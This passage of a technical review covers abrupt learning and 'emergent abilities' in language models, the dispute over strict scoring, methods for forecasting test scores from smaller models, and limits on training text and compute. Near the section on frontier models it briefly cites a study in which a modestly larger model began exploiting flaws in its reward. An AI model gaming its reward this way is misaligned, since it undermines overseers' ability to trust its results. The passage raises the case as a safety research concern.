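As the theory predicts, the data needed to reach the jump grew in proportion to √K, where K is the number of properties, so four times as many properties would double the data needed. But this held only for choosing suitable descriptions. For putting sentences in order, the data needed grew in proportion to K^1.5, so four times as many properties would require eight times as much. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this. Their method also requires knowing what structure the network will learn, which is easy in an invented language but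 hard in real text.

### Jumps that depend on chance

Every training run involves chance, because the network's starting parameters and the order of its data are random. A number called a random seed fixes both. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the seed, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some networks able to do the longer sums and others failing.

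Suppose networks of five increasing sizes learn a skill in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of training runs. A researcher who trains one network of each size might get two failures followed by three successes and report that the skill appears at the third size. With other random seeds, it might seem to appear at the second or fourth. The jump from one network to the next is real, because each network either has the skill or lacks it, but the probability of learning the skill rises steadily with size.

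In the addition experiment, too, the most common score jumped at a particular size, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. But there was a real threshold in depth. One-layer networks never succeeded, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly once networks had three layers. This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a single series of models would have given a misleading estimate of how large a network must be to succeed.

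Because training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and replaced part of its final layers with random numbers. They trained 80 of these copies on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most copies could not answer in the right format. At 10% the copies split into two clusters, and above 20% they all did about as well as random guessing or better. A model three times larger reached that level consistently at 10%.

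The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss on the questions instead of accuracy. Loss on the training text, however, varied smoothly around a single peak. Pretraining loss can therefore be predictable across a set of runs even when skills are not. The skill in this experiment was modest, since much of it was learning the answer format, and the original model already had it. But a frontier developer usually can't afford to repeat a full training run, so when it sees a new ability, it may not know whether the ability required that much scale or whether an earlier run was unlucky.

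### Abrupt learning in language-model pretraining

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for similar jumps in Pythia language models, which trained on ordinary text from the start. The models had 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, all the models with 160 million parameters or more succeeded, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, though the step varied with the seed. In a typical case, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two snapshots 1,000 steps apart, in a run of 143,000 steps.

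They then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the snapshot after the jump and imposed them on the snapshot before it. The earlier model gained most of the ability, so it must already have had most of the other components. A network can therefore fail almost completely at a skill even when it lacks only one component.

In a simpler task, a network had to find which 3 of 16 bits determined each part of the answer. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network found the right bits for one part. Steering its attention to the right bits almost entirely removed these plateaus. Without this help, networks given 32 bits learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless the pattern was very simple. Networks may still make progress during a plateau. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that small transformers often solve the easier parts of a task during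 a plateau, and that their attention gradually moves towards the right pattern before the loss drops.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest link between controlled experiments and larger models. The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with different amounts of practice sentences for answering questions such as which of two countries is larger. When practice sentences made up 0.01% of the data, the models never learned to compare areas. They first favoured the country they had read about more often, then picked whichever name came first or last. At 0.1%, they began to compare areas after about 2,500 steps and improved steadily from there. At 1%, they began within the first 1,000 steps.

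Chan and colleagues then examined OLMo-2, a family of open models trained without these added sentences. The 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models still guessed by position at the end of the main stage of pretraining. The 13-billion-parameter model began to compare areas after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion tokens. The larger models therefore adopted these strategies in the order seen in the small experiments. The researchers could not vary the data at that scale, so they did not establish why the larger models succeeded.

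It is less clear whether anything like grokking happens in pretraining. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) finds delayed learning of grammatical rules in models with 35 to 130 million parameters, along with changes in their attention. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) describes "local" grokking in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters, but performance on other tasks improved steadily once the model had memorised enough data.

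Networks can learn gradually from broad text but abruptly from a single task. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that language models' internal representations of numbers develop gradually from the start of pretraining. In the paper's experiments with transformers trained only on three-digit addition, one run suddenly learned to solve new sums, while another with a different random seed never did.

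### From small networks to frontier models

A jump during one training run need not produce a jump between one model and the next. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed in every model they studied with more than one layer, and in large models they formed only 1–2% of the way through training. The improvement was also about the same at every size, so comparing only the finished models would have shown no jump.

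A jump during training shows up as a difference between models only if the smaller model finishes training without making the jump. This happened with OLMo-2, where the ability to compare countries was missing at 7 billion parameters and present at 13 billion. Comparing finished models can also make learning look more abrupt than it was. If each generation uses ten times the compute of the last, an ability that improves gradually over that range will seem to appear all at once. The developer could track the improvement by testing snapshots during the run, but outsiders see only the released model.

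Another difference is that small experiments often train on a single task, so learning it changes the whole loss. With broad text, as in the quantization model, a jump in one skill barely affects the average loss. Olsson and colleagues note that even learning arithmetic would have a microscopic effect on the loss curve. The formation of induction heads and BERT's learning of grammar were visible in the loss curve because both help with predictions almost everywhere in the text.

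However, narrow jumps can still occur when averaging hides them, and a narrow ability can matter a great deal. Olsson and colleagues argue for studying abrupt learning partly because dangerous behaviour might also appear abruptly. Nanda and colleagues cite a study in which making a model just 30% larger could be enough for it to start exploiting flaws in its reward.

This argument deserves more weight if important abilities resemble the ones in these experiments. Continuing a repeated sequence required a few attention patterns. Carrying out a cyberattack or a research project takes many skills, which a model would probably learn at different times. The model's success rate might then rise gradually, or stay near zero until it learned the last essential skill. None of these experiments tested such an ability. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments covered only elementary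 tasks in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

Developers could get some warning by testing snapshots for specific abilities and by training several smaller models with different seeds, but both methods require knowing which abilities to test for. To find hidden progress inside the network, researchers also have to know the mechanism behind an ability well enough to recognise an unfinished version of it.

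## Tests across model sizes: emergent abilities and the scoring dispute

Small networks can learn a skill abruptly during training. Researchers check whether language models also gain abilities abruptly as developers scale them up by giving the same test to finished models of different sizes and looking for sharp jumps in the scores. In 2022 two groups reported many such jumps. Others replied that strict scoring had created the jumps. Since then the argument has largely turned to the practical question of whether anyone can forecast a large model's scores from small models.

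### The first reports

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, noted that developers could predict a large model's overall loss but not its specific abilities. Their clearest example was three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of models from OpenAI. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. In the original GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the 13-billion-parameter model solved half of the two-digit additions, and the largest model solved all of them.

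Another example was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. Those sizes differ by a factor of almost fifty, so the comparison can't show whether scores rose abruptly or gradually between them.

Ganguli and colleagues compared abilities to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

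Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the usual definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it just by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In practice, they looked for scores that stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above it. The table lists some of their examples, with the smallest model that showed each ability.

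| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the working | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Gaining from written-out reasoning on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
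| Answering trick questions truthfully | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling apart two senses of a word | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row shows that an ability can appear with further scaling even after performance has stayed flat across smaller models. GPT-3 did no better than chance at telling word senses apart, and its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault. They suggested training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3, and the ability appeared when the company scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

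Some training techniques also worked only in large models at first. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but helped a model with 68 billion. Another team soon got the same benefit in smaller models with a different design. Wei and colleagues therefore cautioned that better data or training could lower the threshold for an ability.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" raised the possibility that scoring was partly responsible for the sudden jumps. On six of the paper's emergent tasks, small models assigned more probability to the correct answers as they grew, while their scores stayed near chance. But the paper described this explanation as incomplete, because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only had to choose between a few options.

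### How strict scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this possibility into a general argument. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If mistakes are independent, the model's chance of success is its per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of mistakes |
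|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy on each step only doubles, but the success rate rises by a factor of about 900. The same improvement would therefore look steady to someone counting mistakes and sudden to someone counting perfect answers.

The same argument connects scores to loss. If a model's loss on each token of the answer is ℓ, it gets that token right with probability e^(−ℓ) and, assuming mistakes are independent, gets n tokens in a row right with probability e^(−nℓ). When ℓ falls smoothly as models grow, the score follows an S-shaped curve, and for longer answers the rise occurs in larger models. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes aren't independent, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

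Short tests make the rise look even sharper. A model with a 0.1% success rate will probably score zero on a 100-problem test, the same as a model that can't do the task at all. Testing only a few large models adds to the effect, because the steep part of the curve may fall between two of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by testing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on the four GPT-3 models then available, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When only exactly correct answers counted, accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by counting the token changes, additions and deletions needed to correct each answer, and the improvement became smooth. When they generated more test problems, they found that even the smallest model got some answers exactly right.

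A rough calculation suggests that strict scoring accounts for only part of GPT-3's jump on three-digit addition. If a correct sum requires three independent correct digits, the scores of 8% and 80% correspond to accuracies of about 43% and 93% on each digit. Accuracy per digit therefore slightly more than doubled between two neighbouring models, which is still a large gain but much smaller than the tenfold rise in the score. If the loss on each digit had fallen only as fast as the size penalty in the Chinchilla formula, the larger model would have scored about 35%. Addition evidently improved much faster than text prediction in general.

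Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests from many researchers, and found possible emergence under at most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring methods. In a separate list that Wei had compiled by hand, exact matching and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities. The 92% figure is weaker evidence than the rescoring, because if most tests use those two methods, most jumps will appear under them whatever their cause. Schaeffer and colleagues add that anyone who searches hundreds of tests, dozens of scoring methods and about ten model families will find some jumps by chance.

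Researchers also produced new "emergent abilities" on purpose. Small image networks got steadily better at reconstructing pictures, but they seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff.

Schaeffer made a stronger claim in public than in the paper, telling Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper claims only that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages, and it states that large language models might still have emergent abilities.

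### What the critique leaves unexplained

In many uses, partial credit is worth little. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* gives an example in favour of partial credit, which is that 376 is a much better answer to 100 plus 278 than −9.34. Wei replied to the critique by saying that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. Likewise, a program meant to break into a computer either works or fails, and if it works, the model's years of gradual progress towards writing it do not reduce the harm to victims.

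This matters more for long tasks. If a task takes 100 steps and the model can't correct its mistakes, 95% accuracy on each step gives a 0.6% chance of success, and 99% gives 37%. A model that moved between those two levels would go from useless to useful at the task, even though a careful observer might have predicted the change. The critique therefore bears more on whether jumps are predictable than on whether they matter. It is also incomplete on predictability because, as the computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine, it doesn't explain how to predict when a score will rise abruptly, or under which scoring method.

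Other researchers looked for thresholds that remain when the scoring is continuous. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters, followed the same curves of score against loss.

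On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and the English and translated Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The answer format can't fully explain the delay, since scores on a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the four benchmarks were harder.

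For the two exams, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which doesn't jump just because one option narrowly overtakes another. They still found the threshold. They also used the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues had used this score to make the jumps of Google's LaMDA models disappear. The score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement didn't reflect knowledge.

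A continuous measure can show smooth progress that has little to do with the ability in question. For example, suppose a model does no better than chance on a four-option exam but always gives one option a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, is 1.02. If it learns to give every option 0.25, its score improves to 0.75, although it is still no better at picking the right answer.

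Still, the scores reported by Du and colleagues rose gradually, rather than jumping, once loss fell below 2.2. A forecaster who saw only the flat part of the curves would have missed the change, but testing models just past the threshold would have revealed the early gains. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this experiment, because loss depends on the text and the tokenizer. The four benchmarks are two exams and two versions of the same maths test, so they are closer to two independent cases. Du and colleagues also say there is no guarantee that more thresholds lie beyond the scales they studied.

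### Forecasting scores from smaller models

If someone can predict an ability before training the model that will have it, the label "emergent" matters much less. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt. The company forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, from models with at most a thousandth. For the second forecast it used the law

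−(average of log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

where C is compute and α and k are fitted constants. Taking logarithms gives a small model credit for going from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored below the forecast on the easiest. However, the method applies only to problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, so it excludes abilities that small models lack entirely.

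OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that reversed. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, in which models judge whether a bet was wise given the odds and not the outcome, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better than all of them.

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to detect abilities that ordinary tests score as zero. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt each problem until it succeeds once or twice, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. A model that first succeeds on its 20,000th attempt gets an estimated success rate of 0.005%. The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used those with up to 1.5 billion to forecast the performance of the largest.

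| Test | Forecast | Actual score | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% error featured in the paper's abstract is the smallest of the four. The forecasts also extrapolated only a short way, because the largest model used only about two and a half times the compute of the next largest. But they show that ability can improve steadily while a test score stays at zero.

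Hu and colleagues assumed that the success rate follows e^(−cN^(−a)), where N is the number of parameters and c and a are constants for the task. This is the same strict-scoring curve, with loss falling as a power law. GPT-3's addition scores fit it fairly well. If a model with 6 billion parameters had scored exactly 1%, a curve through that point and the 8% at 13 billion would predict 72% at 175 billion, compared with the actual 80%. Two points chosen in hindsight are weak evidence, but anyone who measured the small models precisely enough may have been able to roughly predict the most famous example of emergence.

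Not every task fits this curve. On five of eight tasks that required picking up unusual patterns from a few examples, success rates accelerated faster than the formula allows, so forecasts extrapolated from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

Hu and colleagues proved that strict scoring of many steps can't explain this acceleration. If each step improves at its own steady rate, the easy steps improve quickly and the hardest one eventually limits overall progress, which slows relative to the formula. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. A curve based on two such mechanisms fitted the data better, but it was also more flexible, and they call their test superficial.

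Another approach uses many existing models instead of training new ones. Curves in the original reports of emergence were often based on about five models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. Three factors explained about 97% of the differences between models, and a single factor for general ability explained nearly 80%. Ruan and colleagues then predicted a model's score on a new task by feeding a weighted sum of these factors into an S-shaped curve.

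Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves on 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones, using four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With more models, the sudden jumps became smooth curves, and the forecasts were accurate even where the weaker models scored only slightly above chance. Ruan and colleagues also published their curves in advance, and these remained accurate for 20 models released in the following months.

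By then the original thresholds were out of date. Many models trained with less compute than GPT-3 did arithmetic almost perfectly, so Ruan and colleagues had to exclude more of them to make the forecast a real test.

Their method can't be used directly to plan a training run, because it predicts a model's score on one task from that model's scores on other tasks, which nobody has until the model exists. Forecasts across all the model families from compute alone were much less accurate. Within one family, general ability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. A developer could therefore forecast general ability from compute, then use that to forecast the task score, but the errors of both steps would add up.

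In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues addressed the harder case in which every available model still performs at chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, which have higher loss, and that more fine-tuning data moves the threshold further. They measured this shift with different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results. They then extrapolated back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast the loss at which a model will show the ability without fine-tuning.

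Snell and colleagues tested this on snapshots of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. Near Chinchilla's scale, reducing loss by 0.1 would take more than ten times the compute, but OpenLLaMA's snapshots were at an earlier stage, where loss falls faster. In the best cases, they could predict an ability from models with a quarter of the compute needed to show it. That fourfold difference is smaller than the gap in compute between many successive generations of models. Like Du and colleagues, they found that the threshold on MMLU remained when they scored by the probability of the correct answer.

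These successes involved few tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple function of loss on only 18, or 39%. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat before climbing along an S-shaped curve, which is the only one of these patterns that resembles emergence. Lourie and colleagues count S-shaped curves as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate, while Ruan and colleagues count them as a success, so the two findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

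Details of the set-up can also change the trend. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell as models grew in one project but followed a clean curve in another, although both projects trained models on the same collection of web text. The projects differed in model design and the wording of the test, among other things. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of web text, the training dataset that seemed to produce the better models sometimes changed. Forecasts are therefore safest when the developer keeps the data, design and test fixed, which rarely happens between one frontier model and the next.

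### Newer methods and the dispute in 2026

Recent work has extended the range of these forecasts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports predictions of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's success rate, based on Pythia models trained with less compute. The predictions were useful when those models used at least about a hundredth of its compute, and unreliable below that.

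In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found a way to get information from models that score zero. They give the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and measure how its score rises with the amount of help. Help acts much like extra scale, so a weak model with a large hint scores much like a stronger model with a small one. They fit a single S-shaped surface relating score to compute and help, then use it to predict how a large model would score with no help.

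Van Adrichem and colleagues ran their main test on Delphi, a series of open models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Without hints, models stayed near zero on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points, a thousandfold extrapolation in compute. An ordinary fit to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points.

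Across several model families and harder tests, including competition mathematics, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. This is strong evidence that some abilities that appear abruptly can be predicted well in advance. But the main comparisons exclude cases where every model in a family scored zero, so they don't show how often the method would predict a jump that doesn't happen. Delphi's largest model also used less compute than GPT-3 did in 2020, and nobody has published a comparable test on today's frontier models.

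Reference works still treat the question as open. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, stresses that these abilities are hard to predict from smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as appearing suddenly past a threshold, but notes that the suddenness is disputed and cites the mirage argument. Broad averages are less controversial. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a comparison of 31 models on 12 benchmarks in which the correlation between text-prediction error and test scores was about −0.95.

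Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the word "emergent" should mean. Strict scoring and sparse data exaggerated some of the early jumps, and the evidence from rescoring is strong. But some thresholds remain under continuous scoring, and on some tasks improvement accelerates in a way strict scoring can't explain. Whether such a change surprises people depends heavily on what they measured beforehand. In 2022 forecasters could learn almost nothing from a row of zero scores, but they can now use repeated sampling, fine-tuning and hints to find a trend among models that all score zero. As with the warning signs in small networks, though, they have to know which ability to test for, and most of these methods also need correct answers or worked solutions.

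## Limits on data, compute and money

The scaling results described so far come from models that had more text and computing power than their predecessors. Continuing along the same curves will require much more of both, and the money to pay for them. People who expect a slowdown think that at least one of these inputs will run short. In late 2026 the tightest limit is the supply of AI chips and the competition for them inside each company. Developers have postponed the shortage of text, which many people expected to come first. The largest uncertainty is whether customers and investors will pay for the training runs that current trends imply after about 2028.

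### Why steady progress needs growing inputs

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by somewhat less than the one before. To keep loss falling at a roughly steady pace, a developer must therefore multiply its compute every year rather than add the same number of chips.

| Yearly growth in compute | Years to get a tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.7 |
| 3 times | 2.1 |
| 2.2 times | 2.9 |
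| 1.4 times | 6.8 |

The last row is roughly what a company would get if its spending stopped growing. Vladimir Nesov, who writes forecasts of AI hardware on LessWrong, cites an Epoch AI estimate in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year. With flat spending, progress from scaling would be about four times slower than in the first row, even though every scaling law still held. Someone who plotted loss by date would see the curve flatten and might wrongly conclude that scaling had stopped working.

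### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?*, by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, is the best-known estimate of the text supply. In the 2022 version, they forecast that developers would use up high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, before 2026. In the 2024 revision, they also counted ordinary web pages, because developers had learned to filter these well enough to train good models. They estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). If the trends of the time continued, the largest training datasets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

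Progress continued after the first deadline passed. Few developers still disclose how much text they use, but Nesov notes that, among 2025 models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion.

The design of a model affects how soon 300 trillion tokens becomes too few. At six operations per parameter per token, a run with compute C and a best ratio of r tokens per parameter needs about √(rC/6) tokens, so a hundred times the compute needs ten times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found a best ratio of about 20 for Chinchilla, and Meta later measured about 40 for Llama 3. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. Nesov infers from a January 2025 paper on such models that the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is three times higher when an eighth of the parameters are active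 than when all are, and six times higher when about a thirtieth are.

| Design | Tokens per active parameter | Compute at which it needs 300 trillion tokens (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters active, Chinchilla's ratio | 20 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ |
| All parameters active, Llama 3's ratio | 40 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| One eighth active | 120 | 4.5 × 10²⁷ |
| About one thirtieth active | 240 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |

Mixtures of experts thus use up the available text with much less compute. By the same estimates, they also need only a third or a sixth of the compute to match a standard model, so the models in the last three rows are of about the same quality. Switching to mixtures of experts therefore makes the shortage come sooner but doesn't lower the quality that models can reach before it.

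The largest training run so far used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data, less than any row of the table. A developer training at that scale might want 100 to 200 trillion tokens. That is more than Qwen 3 had and could exceed the stock if the true figure is near the bottom of Villalobos's range.

### Reading the same text again

The usual scaling laws assume a fresh supply of text, and Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, treats training with limited data as a separate case. The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how well this works in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, using about 400 training runs with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens. They fitted the formula

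D′ = U · [1 + 15.4 · (1 − e^(−(n−1)/15.4))]

where U is the number of unique tokens, n is the number of passes over them, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been worth the same. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, which is almost as good as having four times as much. Ten passes are worth 7.8 times and forty passes 15 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times. If the formula holds for larger datasets, repetition could stretch the stock of text severalfold before the returns became poor.

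Repeating data may help less with larger datasets. In the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, a reader pointed out that the experiments on repeating data used less than a trillion tokens. A dataset of 40 trillion tokens may already contain the same fact in many different wordings, so a second pass might add less. Another reader replied that some things appear only once in a hundred billion or a trillion tokens, and that a model still benefits from seeing those again. That reply fits the quantization model, in which a model learns increasingly rare pieces as training continues. Neither reader had a test at the 40-trillion-token scale.

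Newer work suggests that the returns also depend on the training recipe. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, extended the loss formula to repeated data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P · (R−1)^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ − (gain from combining models)

The first three terms are those of the Chinchilla formula, with R passes over U unique tokens. The fourth is the loss added by overfitting, in which the model memorises its training text. It is zero for a single pass and grows with more passes or a larger model. Vegesna and colleagues limited this added loss with much stronger weight decay, the technique that also makes small networks grok. They also combined the predictions of several models. On a fixed dataset, loss then kept falling as compute grew, whereas with earlier training methods it eventually rose.

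Their formula, extrapolated to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ FLOP, gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's rule. This is far beyond anything they trained, and they report that their settings stayed near-optimal only up to 16 times the compute used in the fit. The result still weakens the idea that a fixed stock of text sets a fixed limit on loss, since a developer can make up for limited text by paying for more compute.

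Developers who need more tokens can also repeat good data instead of filtering less strictly. In one of Muennighoff's experiments, models trained for two passes on the half of a dataset that most resembled Wikipedia did better than models trained for one pass on the whole dataset. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that, with a suitable training recipe, up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset could beat one pass over an unfiltered dataset ten times larger. Nesov suspects that the data needed for a trillion-dollar training system could be worse than a sixtieth pass over the best text. Developers would then do best to repeat good documents many times and poor ones rarely or never. The number of tokens on the web is therefore a poor guide to when data will run out.

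### Synthetic text, images and video

Developers can also have models write new training text. The best-known objection is "model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose variety. Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them, draws 100 numbers from the new curve, and keeps repeating the process. With the standard fit, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round, because a finite sample tends to miss the extremes. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is about 37% of the original, and the rare values have disappeared first.

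Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found the same tendency in language models. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on the first model's output, and repeated this for several generations. Perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28. When they kept 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, the models deteriorated only slightly.

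In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues disputed the assumption that synthetic text replaces earlier data, since developers don't delete human text when they add synthetic text. In a simple regression model, replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If each generation's output is instead added to all the earlier data, including the original, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value, because the contributions follow the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on. Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern. Collapse is therefore a danger for a careless developer, but a weak reason to expect the whole field to stall.

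Even if synthetic text doesn't cause collapse, it may still not be able to replace human text. A model that writes about history, for example, can't add facts it never learned. Synthetic text helps most when it can be checked outside the model, such as by running a program or putting a proof through a checker, or when it restates existing text in a form that is easier to learn from. Moonshot AI's technical report on its *Kimi K2* model (2025) describes a test of restatement. A model trained for ten passes over the original documents answered 24% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 29% after one pass over ten rewritten versions. That gain is useful, but it came from the same underlying facts.

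Images and video are the other large source of training data. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that they could plausibly triple the amount available. Nesov's more recent projections assume 200 trillion unique tokens, of which perhaps half are text. The benefit of such data to language models is less certain. One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* recalled an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a video frame is far harder to predict than a token, because a model can list every possible next token but not every possible next frame.

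### How large the largest runs are

The compute used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database. The record is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. GPT-4, released three and a half years earlier, probably took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in pretraining. The record has therefore grown about 45-fold since GPT-4, or 3-fold a year, which is slower than the long-run trend. Pretraining compute alone may have grown more slowly still, because Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* also includes fine-tuning.

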